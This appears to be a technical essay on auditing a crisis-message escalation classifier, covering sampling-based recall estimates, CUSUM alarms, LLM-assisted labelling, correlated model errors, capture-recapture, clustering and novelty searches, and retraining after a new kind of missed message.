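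If reviewers found four misses in the changed month, they would estimate 1,300 misses and a recall of 78.9%, close to the true 80.8%. But a count of four can vary a lot by chance, so the 95% interval runs from about 350 to 3,300 misses, or a recall between 59% and 93%. To estimate recall with a standard error of two percentage points, reviewers would have to read about 51,000 unescalated messages, twice as many as they open for all their other work.

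### A month with no misses

The chance that a sample of 3,000 contains no misses is (1 − 0.00026)³⁰⁰⁰, or about 46%, in the baseline month and about 3% in the changed month. A sample with no misses is therefore fairly good evidence against a change this large, but it doesn't show that the gate misses nothing.

The *rule of three* puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/*n* when reviewers find no misses in *n* messages. The bound is the rate *p* at which a sample would have only a 5% chance of containing no misses, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3.0/*n* for small *p*. With a sample of 3,000 messages the bound is 0.1%, which allows up to 975 misses among all the messages that were not escalated. The service could then report only that recall is at least 83%, although the gate's true recall is 95%.

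Large platforms have the same problem. Meta's *Prevalence metric* explains that the company's samples can give only an upper limit on how often very rarely seen violations are viewed.

### Adding up the monthly counts

One month's count is a poor estimate, but staff can combine several by running a CUSUM on the number of misses found each month. For counts like these, the best allowance to subtract from each month's count is the difference between the two expected counts divided by the difference between their logarithms. Here that is 1.8, which is rounded to 2 to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows a possible run in which the heart-pill messages begin in month 6 and the alarm sounds when the total reaches 2.

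| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses found | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With these settings, the audit detects the change after 1.9 months on average and gives about one false alarm every nine years. The cumulative sum of daily escalations took almost five months to detect the same change and gave a false alarm every year. The audit does better with only 3,000 messages because the change more than quadruples the number of misses it finds, but raises escalations by 0.3%. Even so, the gate would miss about 1,700 heart-pill messages before the alarm.

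Estimating the false-alarm rate requires knowing the normal number of misses. A year of baseline audits would find only about nine misses, so the estimate of that number could easily be wrong by a third. If the true baseline were 375 misses a month instead of 250, a false alarm would occur about once every 27 months, which is still tolerable.

### Sampling high scores more heavily

Most familiar misses score just below the threshold, so reviewers find more of them by reading more messages from that range. Suppose the 5% of unescalated messages with the highest scores, about 48,800 messages, contain 80% of the familiar misses. Staff draw 1,000 messages from this group and 2,000 from the other 926,500.

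The estimate then needs weights, because a message in the top group was more likely to be selected. Each miss found there represents 48,800/1,000, or about 49 misses, and each one found in the rest represents about 463. If reviewers find eight in the top group and two in the rest, the estimate is 8 × 49 + 2 × 463, or about 1,320. Without weights, ten misses in 3,000 messages would give an estimate of 3,250.

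*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on software testing, used a language model to screen papers for relevance. The model kept 178 papers and discarded 2,067. Two people then checked all the kept papers and a 10% sample of the discarded ones. They judged 114 of the kept papers relevant and found one relevant paper among the 207 discarded ones they read. The reported recall of 99.1% is 114/115, which counts only the papers they checked. Each paper in the 10% sample represents ten discarded papers, so the model probably discarded about ten relevant papers, and its recall over the whole collection was nearer 92%. The confidence interval for the share of discarded papers that were relevant is 0.01% to 2.66%, and at the upper end recall would be only 67%.

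Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, samples this way every day to measure how often users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that gives each item its own chance of selection. The chance is proportional to

*C*(*s*^*γ* + *ε*),

where *C* is the number of times users saw the item, *s* is its risk score, *γ* sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and *ε* is a small constant that keeps every item's chance above zero. The system then weights each item by one over its chance of selection. A gate that counts messages equally would leave out *C*.

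In production, sampling high-scoring items more often raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas. The number of labels needed falls by less, because unequal weights add variance. In a simulation, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by 46%. With *γ* = 4, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with *γ* = 1 because a few items with very large weights dominated the estimate.

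Dobi and colleagues also tested what happens when the scores get worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, and the intervals widened by 27% or 63%. This is good evidence that weighted estimates can stay accurate when the scores become less accurate overall, but the simulation did not include a group of violations that all score very low.

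A new kind of message that scored low would cause more trouble. Suppose the 900 missed heart-pill messages each scored a tenth of the average for unescalated messages, and a service sampled 3,000 messages each month in proportion to their scores. The sample would contain none of the 900 in about three months out of four. When it contained one, that message would count as 3,250 misses. The estimate would be correct on average over many years but misleading almost every month.

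### How much of the sample should stay random

Auditing only the highest-scoring messages is even worse. If the top 5% contain 80% of the familiar misses but only 20% of the new ones, they contain 200 + 180 = 380 of the 1,150 misses in the changed month. Reviewers can't find the other 770 even if they read every message in the top 5%. A service that treated 380 as the total number of misses would report a recall of 92.7%.

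Such an audit could still give a useful warning in this example, because the number of misses in the top group nearly doubles. But it would detect nothing if the new messages all scored below that group.

The table compares ways of dividing 3,000 messages between the two groups. For each one, it gives the standard deviation of the weighted estimate of the number of misses.

| From the top 5% | From the rest | Baseline month (250 misses) | Changed month (1,150 misses) |
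|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2,850 | 285 | 611 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 181 | 613 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 193 | 699 |
| 2,400 | 600 | 285 | 1,094 |

The first row is roughly what a purely random sample would contain. The split of 1,000 and 2,000 is as precise in the baseline month as a random sample of 7,400, and it loses almost no precision in the changed month. The last row is no better than random sampling in the baseline month and much worse after the change, even though it puts 80% of the effort where 80% of the familiar misses are. The top group is so small that reviewers quickly learn what they need from it.

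About two-thirds of the sample should therefore come at random from the lower 95% of scores. This conclusion doesn't depend much on the 80% figure. Even if the top group held 95% of the familiar misses, the best split for estimating them would be half and half.

The division also makes a new kind of message easier to notice. In the baseline month, a sample of 2,000 messages from the lower group contains 0.11 misses on average, so reviewers would find one about every nine months. In the changed month, a sample of the same size contains 1.7. An alarm that goes off when reviewers find two or more misses in a month would go off falsely about once in 15 years, and would detect the heart-pill messages in two months on average.

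### Elusion tests in legal review

Lawyers have used audits like this for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over the relevant documents from a collection of hundreds of thousands, and its lawyers use search terms or a classifier to find them. In an *elusion test*, they read a random sample of the *null set*, the documents that the search did not find or that reviewers rejected. The share of relevant documents in that sample is the elusion rate.

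The patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC* shows how hard the result can be to interpret. Deal Genius read 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. O2COOL then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more relevant documents, none of them in the sample. In July 2023 the special master, whom the court had appointed to handle the dispute, wrote that this raised questions about the test's reliability and ordered a review of the documents found by a further search term.

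The order was reasonable, but a sound test would usually have missed those 28 documents, because a random sample of that size has an 89% chance of containing none of them. The two relevant documents found in the sample are consistent with anything from about 60 to 1,780 in the whole null set, so the result did not rule out another 28. A random sample is good for estimating how many relevant documents remain, but a targeted search is better for finding a particular group.

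The sample size in that case is a convention. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), 2,399 documents are enough to estimate elusion with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points, and the number became popular with lawyers. That margin is too wide to be useful for an escalation gate, because it corresponds to about 19,500 unescalated messages, almost four times the number of high-risk messages in the baseline month. If the service accepted any elusion rate below 2%, which the special master gave as an example of a benchmark, both months would pass easily.

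*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) argues that quoting a margin of error for the sample wrongly implies an equally precise estimate of recall. Recall also depends on how many relevant documents the search found. With an elusion rate of 0.026%, the example gate's recall is 95% if reviewers have confirmed 4,750 high-risk messages, but only 50% if they have confirmed 250.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends sampling the documents that reviewers have accepted and rejected as well as the null set. An audit of a gate also needs to sample escalated messages, because a reviewer may wrongly dismiss one, and a sample of unescalated messages would not include it.

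Courts do not always require a party to disclose the result. In 2026, a judge refused the plaintiffs' request for elusion estimates in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, where LinkedIn had used a generative AI tool to select documents, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026). Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* adds that LinkedIn had disclosed that people were checking samples of each type of decision, and the court considered this sufficient.

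### When human reviewers disagree

An audit's main weakness is false positives, which are ordinary messages that a reviewer wrongly marks as high-risk. If reviewers make this mistake on one ordinary message in a thousand, a monthly sample of 3,000 produces about three false misses, compared with 0.8 real ones in the baseline month.

Real reviewers may do worse than that. Dobi and colleagues compared a single trained reviewer with a majority vote of three, using expert judgments as the correct answers. The majority's false-positive rate was lower by 1.9 percentage points in one policy area and 1.3 in another, and its recall was about three points higher in both. Those test sets probably contained more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does, but the comparison is still a good reason to have a second person check every miss that an audit finds. This adds little work because there are only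 a few each month. Having two people read the whole sample would catch misses that the first reader overlooked, but it would double the reading.

Disagreement can also limit the recall any system can appear to reach. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) describes a legal task in which the first reviewer and the expert disagreed so often that the highest possible recall was 64%. If auditors apply a broader standard than the reviewers who handle escalated messages, a gate will seem to miss messages that those reviewers would have dismissed. Both groups should therefore label some of the same messages without seeing each other's answers.

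### Language models as first reviewers

A language model can read far more messages than people can. Pinterest's system uses one to label its samples, and Dobi and colleagues report that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Suppose a model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% reads all the example service's unescalated messages. It flags about 1,200 messages in the baseline month, including 225 real misses, and about 2,009 in the changed month, including 1,035 real misses.

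The raw flags overstate the number of misses, but staff can correct them with the formula used earlier to estimate prevalence from the number of escalations. It is called the *Rogan–Gladen estimator* here, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. The inputs are now the share of unescalated messages that the model flags and the model's own recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*.

In the changed month the formula gives a miss rate of (0.00206 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.118%, which is correct. But the estimate is as sensitive to the false-positive rate, *f*, as before. If the true rate were 0.15% and staff still used 0.1%, they would estimate about 790 misses in the baseline month instead of 250. Measuring *f* with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about 100,000 labelled ordinary messages.

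Studies often use far fewer cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a false-positive rate estimated from 3 errors in 94 cases to correct a model's judgments of whether points from different peer reviews were similar. In the example service, that rate of 3.2% would produce about 31,000 false flags a month, so an estimate this rough could not support a correction.

A better option is for people to read every message the model flags. In the changed month, they would read 2,009 messages and confirm 1,035 misses, compared with three or four from a random sample of 3,000. The calculation then no longer needs the false-positive rate, and dividing 1,035 by the recall of 0.9 gives an estimate of 1,150 misses in total.

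The corrected estimate will be too low if the model's recall is worse on new kinds of misses than on familiar ones. Suppose the model fails on the same kinds of messages as the gate and flags only 10% of the 900 heart-pill messages the gate missed. People would confirm 225 familiar misses and 90 new ones, and the corrected estimate would be 350 instead of 1,150. Old labels can't reveal this error, because the model still finds 90% of the familiar misses.

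Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that when researchers measure a model's error rates in one setting and reuse them in another, any mismatch biases the corrected estimate in proportion to 1/*J*, where *J* = *r* − *f*. In a test on biology questions, one judging model had a *J* of 0.09 on one system's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, the corrected estimate indicated with high confidence that the less accurate system was the more accurate one.

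Fiedler found another estimator, *PPI++*, more reliable. Applied to an audit, it starts from the rate that people found in a random sample of this month's messages and adjusts it with the model's flags:

human rate in the sample + *λ*(model's flag rate on all messages − model's flag rate in the sample).

*λ* reflects how well the flags track the human labels. If the model is useless, *λ* is close to zero and the estimate relies on the human audit alone. In the changed month, using the flags would reduce the variance of a random audit by about 46% if the model's recall were 90% on every kind of message, but by only about 7% if it shared the gate's blind spot. This gain is much smaller than the Rogan–Gladen correction seems to offer, but the estimate no longer depends on how the model performed last year. The estimate of *λ* is uncertain when the sample contains only three or four misses.

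### Models that miss the same messages

Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two chatbot answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, averaged 92% accuracy on one set, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

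If the errors of *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ*, the judges provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The correlation among these three was 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was much lower, at 0.07, so a small model may be a more useful second reader than another leading one.

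*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar pattern earlier. When two models in one collection of multiple-choice tests were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more of their errors. None of these tests used missed crisis messages, so the correlation for an escalation gate could be higher or lower.

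A model reviewer can also detect a problem without recording it in a form that anyone uses. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their own company's food-ordering chatbot. The chatbot's automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. When a check never flags anything, no correction formula can recover the true defect rate from its results.

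The model had often detected the problems. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. But it could score only three qualities, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about orders and confirmations under "brand voice", and the automatic check didn't use the scores. A model that checks unescalated messages only for suicide and self-harm could make the same mistake with a message from someone who has stopped taking heart pills. Asking it to record any danger to life, and having a person read those notes, would make this less likely.

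### Two detectors and their overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by *capture–recapture*. In an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023), they mark seven fish and release them. If 40% of the fish in a later catch are marked, the seven were probably about 40% of the population, which gives a total of about 17.

The same reasoning works with a gate and a second detector that reads every message. If the gate finds *n*₁ high-risk messages, the second detector finds *n*₂, and both find *m*, the estimated total is *n*₁*n*₂/*m*. In the baseline month, the gate finds 4,750. A second detector with a recall of 90% that errs independently finds 4,500, of which the gate also found 4,275. The formula gives 4,750 × 4,500/4,275, or 5,000, and doesn't require knowing either detector's recall.

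The method fails when both detectors tend to miss the same messages. The table shows the changed month, in which the true number of misses is 1,150. The second detector catches 90% of the familiar messages throughout.

| Second detector on the 1,000 heart-pill messages | Estimated misses |
|---|---|
| Finds 90%, independently of the gate | 1,150 |
| Finds 10%, independently of the gate | 356 |
| Finds the same 100 as the gate | 249 |

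In the second row, the detectors' errors are independent within each kind of message, but the estimate is still far too low because heart-pill messages are hard for both detectors. Two language models are therefore a poor pair of detectors. User complaints might make a better second detector, since people complain for reasons unrelated to the gate's score, although many people in danger never complain.

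A random sample is the safest choice because only chance decides which messages are in it. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) combines disease reports with random testing. In simulations with about 1,000 cases and 300 tests, adding the reports reduced the standard deviation of the estimated total from 278 with random testing alone to 239. An escalation service already gets this benefit when it adds its confirmed escalations to the estimate from its audit of messages that were not escalated.

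### Outcomes that arrive later

Staff can find some missed messages without an audit. If a patient goes to hospital, a family complains, or the same person later sends a message that the gate escalates, staff can look back at the person's earlier messages and label any that the gate should have escalated. Similarly, Cerebral's records of crises that its CMD-1 detector missed came from support staff who found them during routine work.

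Later outcomes can warn the service that misses have increased. If 5% of misses led to a recorded event within a month, the service would learn of about 12 misses in the baseline month and 58 in the changed month. But it couldn't estimate recall from these counts without knowing the 5% rate, and the rate may be different for a new kind of message. For example, someone who stops taking heart pills might be well for several months, then go to a hospital that has no connection with the service.

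Reviewers should label the original text before they learn what happened to the writer. Otherwise, hindsight will make some ordinary messages look like misses, because a person can send an ordinary message and be in danger a week later. A message can also be high-risk under the policy even if the writer comes to no harm.

### The cost to privacy

In the baseline month, auditors would read about 3,900 unescalated messages for each miss they found, and in the changed month about 850. Almost all the other messages they read come from people in no danger, who may not expect a stranger to read what they wrote. If auditors read mainly high-scoring messages, they intrude less but find fewer of the new messages.

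Pinterest limits access to its samples, keeps them for a limited time, and gives the labelling model content without user identities. It uses the labels only for measurement and takes no action against users because of them. A crisis line or clinic could adopt most of these rules but would need an exception to the last one. If an auditor reads that someone plans to die tonight, the service needs a way to identify and contact that person. It could store identities separately and let a supervisor look one up only after an auditor marks a message as high-risk. It would also need to audit messages within hours where possible, because a monthly audit could find such a message weeks too late.

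## Identifying a new kind of message and repairing the gate

Suppose an audit of 3,000 unescalated messages finds four misses, three of them from people who have stopped taking their heart pills. The audit supports a rough estimate of the gate's recall, but three examples are too few to show how people usually phrase the problem, let alone to retrain a classifier. Staff need a targeted search to find more. Because that search looks where misses are likely, it can't replace the audit as a measure of how common they are.

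The gate's operators can look for unfamiliar messages, groups of similar messages that have grown, disagreements between the gate and a second model, or signs of trouble outside the messages.

### Distance from known messages

A *novelty score* measures how far a message is from the reference sample. A program converts the message into an embedding and might, for example, average the distances to its ten nearest neighbours among the reference messages. Another common score uses the *Mahalanobis distance*, which compares an embedding *z* with the mean *μ*_c of each known group of messages:

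score = min over *c* of (*z* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*_c),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the known embeddings. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to differences in directions where known messages vary little.

The output is a list of messages ranked by novelty score, and the main work for staff is reading it from the top. In the changed month, a random 1,000 unescalated messages would contain about one of the 900 missed heart-pill messages. If heart-pill messages were ten times as likely as others to be among the 1,000 with the highest novelty scores, staff would find about nine there, which is probably enough for someone to notice a pattern. Most of the rest would be harmless, because song lyrics, a pasted recipe or a message in Hungarian can be further from the reference sample than "I've stopped taking my heart pills".

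A dangerous new message can also look familiar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to try to detect pictures of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats. With larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful dimensions of the embedding raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best dimensions for one set of new images were worse for others, so choosing them required examples of the images to be detected.

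A gate's internal features probably have the same weakness, because the gate is trained only to separate high-risk messages from ordinary ones. An embedding from a general language model is likely to preserve more of the other differences between messages, so it is a better starting point for finding a new kind.

Once staff have a few confirmed examples, they can switch from searching for unfamiliar messages to searching for messages similar to those examples. The game platform Roblox (2025) uses a similar method in Sentinel, which looks for early signs of child endangerment in chat. Sentinel compares each message with two collections, one from users with a clean record and one of about 13,000 examples from conversations that moderators judged harmful. It gives a higher risk score to messages closer to the harmful collection and ignores messages that resemble neither. A novelty search would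 put those ignored messages first, so Sentinel is better suited to finding new variants of a known harm than to finding an entirely new kind of harm.

Sentinel then measures the skewness of each user's scores, because a few worrying messages among hundreds of harmless ones would barely change the average. Trained analysts review the users it flags, and their decisions are used to update the collections. Roblox reports that Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. Roblox does not report how many flags the analysts rejected or how many cases Sentinel missed.

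### Clusters that have grown

A clustering search groups similar messages and lists the groups that have grown since the reference period. Staff should cluster old and recent messages together, because if they fit the clusters to old messages alone, the program has to assign every new message to an old group.

Suppose the example service divides its traffic into 1,000 clusters of about 1,000 messages a month. Random variation would seldom change any cluster by more than about 150 messages from one month to the next. If the heart-pill messages formed their own cluster, its growth from almost nothing to 1,000 messages would stand out. But news, exams and product changes can also make clusters grow by hundreds of messages, and most of that growth is harmless.

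Public health departments have a similar problem when they look for outbreaks with unfamiliar symptoms. *Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that finds new clusters in the short notes that emergency departments write about patients' complaints. Health officials mark clusters as relevant or irrelevant, a judgment of risk that can't be made from a cluster's growth alone, and the system uses their answers to rank later clusters. In a blinded evaluation by New York City's health department, the system found more events of public health interest than an existing method, with a lower false-positive rate.

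Anthropic's Clio is an example of clustering designed to limit how much private text staff read. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts the summaries into embeddings and groups them with k-means.
3. A model gives each cluster a title and description.
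4. Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, from broad subjects to narrow ones.
5. Staff explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by size, growth or safety score.

Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, so a million would cost about $490, plus staff time to review the results.

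For general research, Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which disputes how well such protections work, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. A sample of 100,000 messages from the changed month would contain about 100 heart-pill messages, and at least half of them would have to land in the same cluster to pass that limit. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size limit and the final privacy check, and lets only a few authorised staff see the results.

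Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected misuse after it enabled Claude to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election-related activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules prohibit. Clio also found networks of accounts making similar requests that would have looked harmless one at a time.

To look for missed messages, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate each conversation in a random sample from 1 to 5 for concern. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. Clusters with high scores but few flags pointed to possible misses, including translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers had flagged only 31% of conversations.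 The team treated the model's scores as correct for this analysis, so these clusters are good places to look for misses but can't be used to calculate the classifiers' miss rate.

An average can also hide a rare problem. If 1,000 heart-pill messages with a concern score of 5 were grouped with 19,000 other medication messages that scored 1, the cluster's average would be only 1.2. Listing the highest-scoring messages in each cluster would make the heart-pill messages easier to find. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is unsuited to finding single cases of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent.

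### Disagreement with a second model

A gate learns from labelled examples, so it may fail on a danger that its policy clearly covers but its examples do not. A language model that reads the written policy can catch some of these cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two such models, which take a policy and a message and return a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI recommends them for emerging harms and for services with too few examples to train a good classifier.

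The search produces a list of unescalated messages that the second model classifies as high-risk. Staff are looking for a pattern, so they don't need to run it on all the traffic. A random sample of 100,000 unescalated messages from the changed month would contain about 92 heart-pill messages. A model with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 83 of these, and about 206 messages in total. Anyone reading the 206 should notice how many are about heart pills.

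These models are slow and expensive to run. OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. For self-harm and biology, it saves compute by using small classifiers to choose which content to send to its larger internal model. This works well for routine decisions but not for finding messages the small classifiers miss, because the larger model never receives them. A search should therefore include messages that no earlier filter flagged.

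The second model makes mistakes too. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger version an F1 of 82.9% on one public collection and 79.3% on another. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform this model.

Some disagreements come from unclear policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) gave two models the same complete moderation policy from Bluesky. When the models disagreed, they also tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two researchers reviewed these cases and preferred the policy support Gemma 4 gave in 51% of them, which is little reason to trust either model by default. Someone who knows the policy needs to read the disagreements, and may conclude that the policy needs clearer wording.

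A model that reads the policy also can't find a danger the policy doesn't cover, unless staff run it a second time with a broader instruction, as suggested earlier for model reviewers. Managers could then decide whether to widen the policy.

### Complaints, staff reports and incidents

Reviewers may be the easiest source of leads on a new kind of message. The gate escalates 100 of the 1,000 heart-pill messages in the changed month, so reviewers open about three a day. If they record a reason for each high-risk verdict instead of only pressing "high-risk", a supervisor could notice a new reason appearing 100 times in a month. Otherwise, nobody will see the change unless a reviewer mentions it.

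Complaints and incidents can lead staff to messages that no search of the text would find. But they often arrive late, and tracing one back to the original message can take hours. A single incident doesn't show that a new kind of message exists, because the gate misses about 250 high-risk messages in a normal month. Several incidents with a similar cause are better evidence.

An investigation should establish which part of the system failed. In June 2025, OpenAI flagged and banned the ChatGPT account of a person who, more than seven months later, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company had not told the police about the account because it saw no credible or imminent planning. It discovered a second account only after the police named the suspect.

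OpenAI had therefore detected the first account, but the case went no further because it did not meet the company's criteria for involving the police. Retraining a classifier would not have changed that decision. Global News reports that OpenAI had since loosened the criteria and said it would refer the same account under the new ones. The second account exposed a weakness in the system that detects people who return after a ban.

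The Canadian government also asked OpenAI to re-examine cases it had already flagged. Such a review can find errors made under a policy that has since changed. But in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown warns that a looser standard will lead to more wrongful flags, as happened when automated reports of child abuse images wrongly implicated parents who had photographed their children in the bath.

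We can't tell from the number of referrals whether the change worked. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The total would rise if OpenAI caught more dangerous users, but also if it had more users or referred more harmless ones.

### Checking for faults and harmless surges

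Before changing the gate, staff should check whether the apparent new kind of message comes from a software fault. In the earlier examples of search queries and hospital records, changes in processing or coding caused the shift. A simple test is to run the gate again on 1,000 stored messages from the reference period. If the new scores differ from the recorded ones, the software has changed, perhaps because someone updated the language model that produces the embeddings. Staff should also compare the stored text with what users typed, because a faulty app could cut messages short before they reach the gate.

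Confirming that a surge is harmless is harder. Suppose a cluster grows after a celebrity's death, and staff label a random sample of 200 messages from it and find none that are high-risk. By the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the cluster could still be high-risk, which is three times the usual prevalence. Staff would need to label about 600 messages and find none that are high-risk to be reasonably sure that such messages are no more common in the cluster than in ordinary traffic.

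### Labelling examples

If the danger is real, staff can start with the 100 heart-pill messages that reviewers have already confirmed and search for their nearest neighbours among the unescalated messages. They should label the harmless neighbours too, because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples might learn to escalate every mention of heart pills, including "I've run out of my heart pills, can I get a refill?" Two people should label the difficult cases separately, since any disagreement about the policy will affect the new gate.

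Some of the examples should be kept for testing. All messages from the same person should go in either the training set or the test set, because near-copies in both would make the new gate look better than it is. The test set also needs examples from audits, complaints or incidents. Examples found by the neighbour search resemble the ones that started it, so testing on those alone would give little evidence of how well the gate catches messages that describe the same danger in other words.

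### Lowering the threshold as a stopgap

Labelling and retraining may take weeks, so a service may want to lower the threshold in the meantime. Suppose lowering it raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 4%. In the changed month, this adds 19,880 false positives, and reviewers open nearly 1,500 messages a day instead of 824. If 300 of the missed heart-pill messages score between the old and new thresholds, reviewers open about 67 extra messages for each one they find. If the new messages all score below the new threshold, reviewers find none of them, although they may find some messages of familiar kinds that the classifier had been missing.

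Staff can check this before changing the threshold by looking up the scores of the heart-pill misses already found. If none of 30 randomly sampled misses would cross the new threshold, the change would probably catch fewer than 10% of the rest. In that case, escalating by topic would be better. The medication topic in the earlier example receives 20,000 messages in the changed month. Sending all of them to reviewers would add about as much review work as doubling the false-positive rate, but would catch all 900 missed messages, provided the program had sorted them into that topic.

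Either stopgap can make matters worse if the service has no spare reviewers, because a longer queue delays help for everyone in it, including people whose messages the gate already escalates correctly. A policy-reading model could screen the additional messages first, but it would miss some high-risk ones.

### DriftGuard's monitors and retraining

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that connects monitoring to retraining on two shifts. In the first, a classifier trained on earlier posts from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments, judged later ones from 2017. In the second, a classifier trained on toxic comments from the Jigsaw collection judged DynaHate, a set of hate-speech examples collected to be difficult for classifiers.

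DriftGuard has five monitors:

- The global monitor compares how often short sequences of characters appear in old and new comments, using the Jensen–Shannon distance.
- The identity-harm monitor measures the change in attacks on people's identity, as labelled by human annotators.
- The uncertainty monitor measures the change in average *entropy*, which is highest when a comment's score is 0.5.
- The toxic-risk monitor follows the average score and the share of comments that the classifier calls toxic.
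- The missed-toxicity monitor measures the change in the share of all comments that are toxic but that the classifier lets through.

If any measure exceeds its threshold, the system retrains the classifier. The table shows the results, with alarms in bold.

| Measure | Threshold | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text distance | 0.30 | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Rate of identity attacks | 0.005 | **+0.0325** | not available |
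| Identity-attack score | 0.01 | **+0.0313** | not available |
| Entropy | 0.03 | +0.0065 | **+0.2188** |
| Average toxic score | 0.03 | −0.0007 | **+0.1409** |
| Share called toxic | not reported | −0.0011 | **+0.1653** |
| Missed toxicity | 0.005 | **+0.0123** | **+0.1311** |

The global monitor raised no alarm for either shift, which Xin and colleagues present as evidence that global monitoring is not enough. This result depends heavily on the threshold of 0.30, which they set as an operating choice. They do not report the distance between two samples with no shift between them, so a lower threshold might have detected both shifts without many false alarms.

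The Civil Comments results are less encouraging for a service without labels. The identity-harm monitor used human annotations, and the missed-toxicity monitor used the true labels. None of the measures that a service could calculate from text and scores alone triggered an alert. Xin and colleagues suggest replacing the true labels with delayed reviews or disagreement between models, but did not test either.

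For retraining, they selected 800 recent comments, which they call a *hard mix*. The target was 35% toxic comments with low scores, 25% identity attacks that the classifier was likely to miss, 25% harmless comments with high scores and 15% uncertain cases. They compared this with 800 randomly chosen comments, balanced between toxic and harmless. They retrained on each set using LoRA, which leaves most of a model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights.

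| | No update | Random, balanced | Hard mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, toxic recall | 0.8453 | 0.8501 | 0.8777 |
| Civil Comments, accuracy | 0.8151 | 0.8238 | 0.8334 |
| DynaHate, toxic recall | 0.7107 | 0.8171 | 0.8523 |
| DynaHate, accuracy | 0.5568 | 0.5864 | 0.6010 |

The large gain on DynaHate may come as much from the threshold as from retraining. Xin and colleagues set the retrained models' thresholds on recent labelled comments, aiming for a recall of 0.85, and the hard mix reached 0.8523. The old model kept a threshold set on old data. Lowering it might have raised recall by a similar amount, but they did not test this. The recall and accuracy figures also imply that the false-positive rate on DynaHate rose from about 63% to 71%, which is too high for any escalation service. On Civil Comments, the rate stayed near 21%, so the smaller gain there is better evidence that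 retraining helped.

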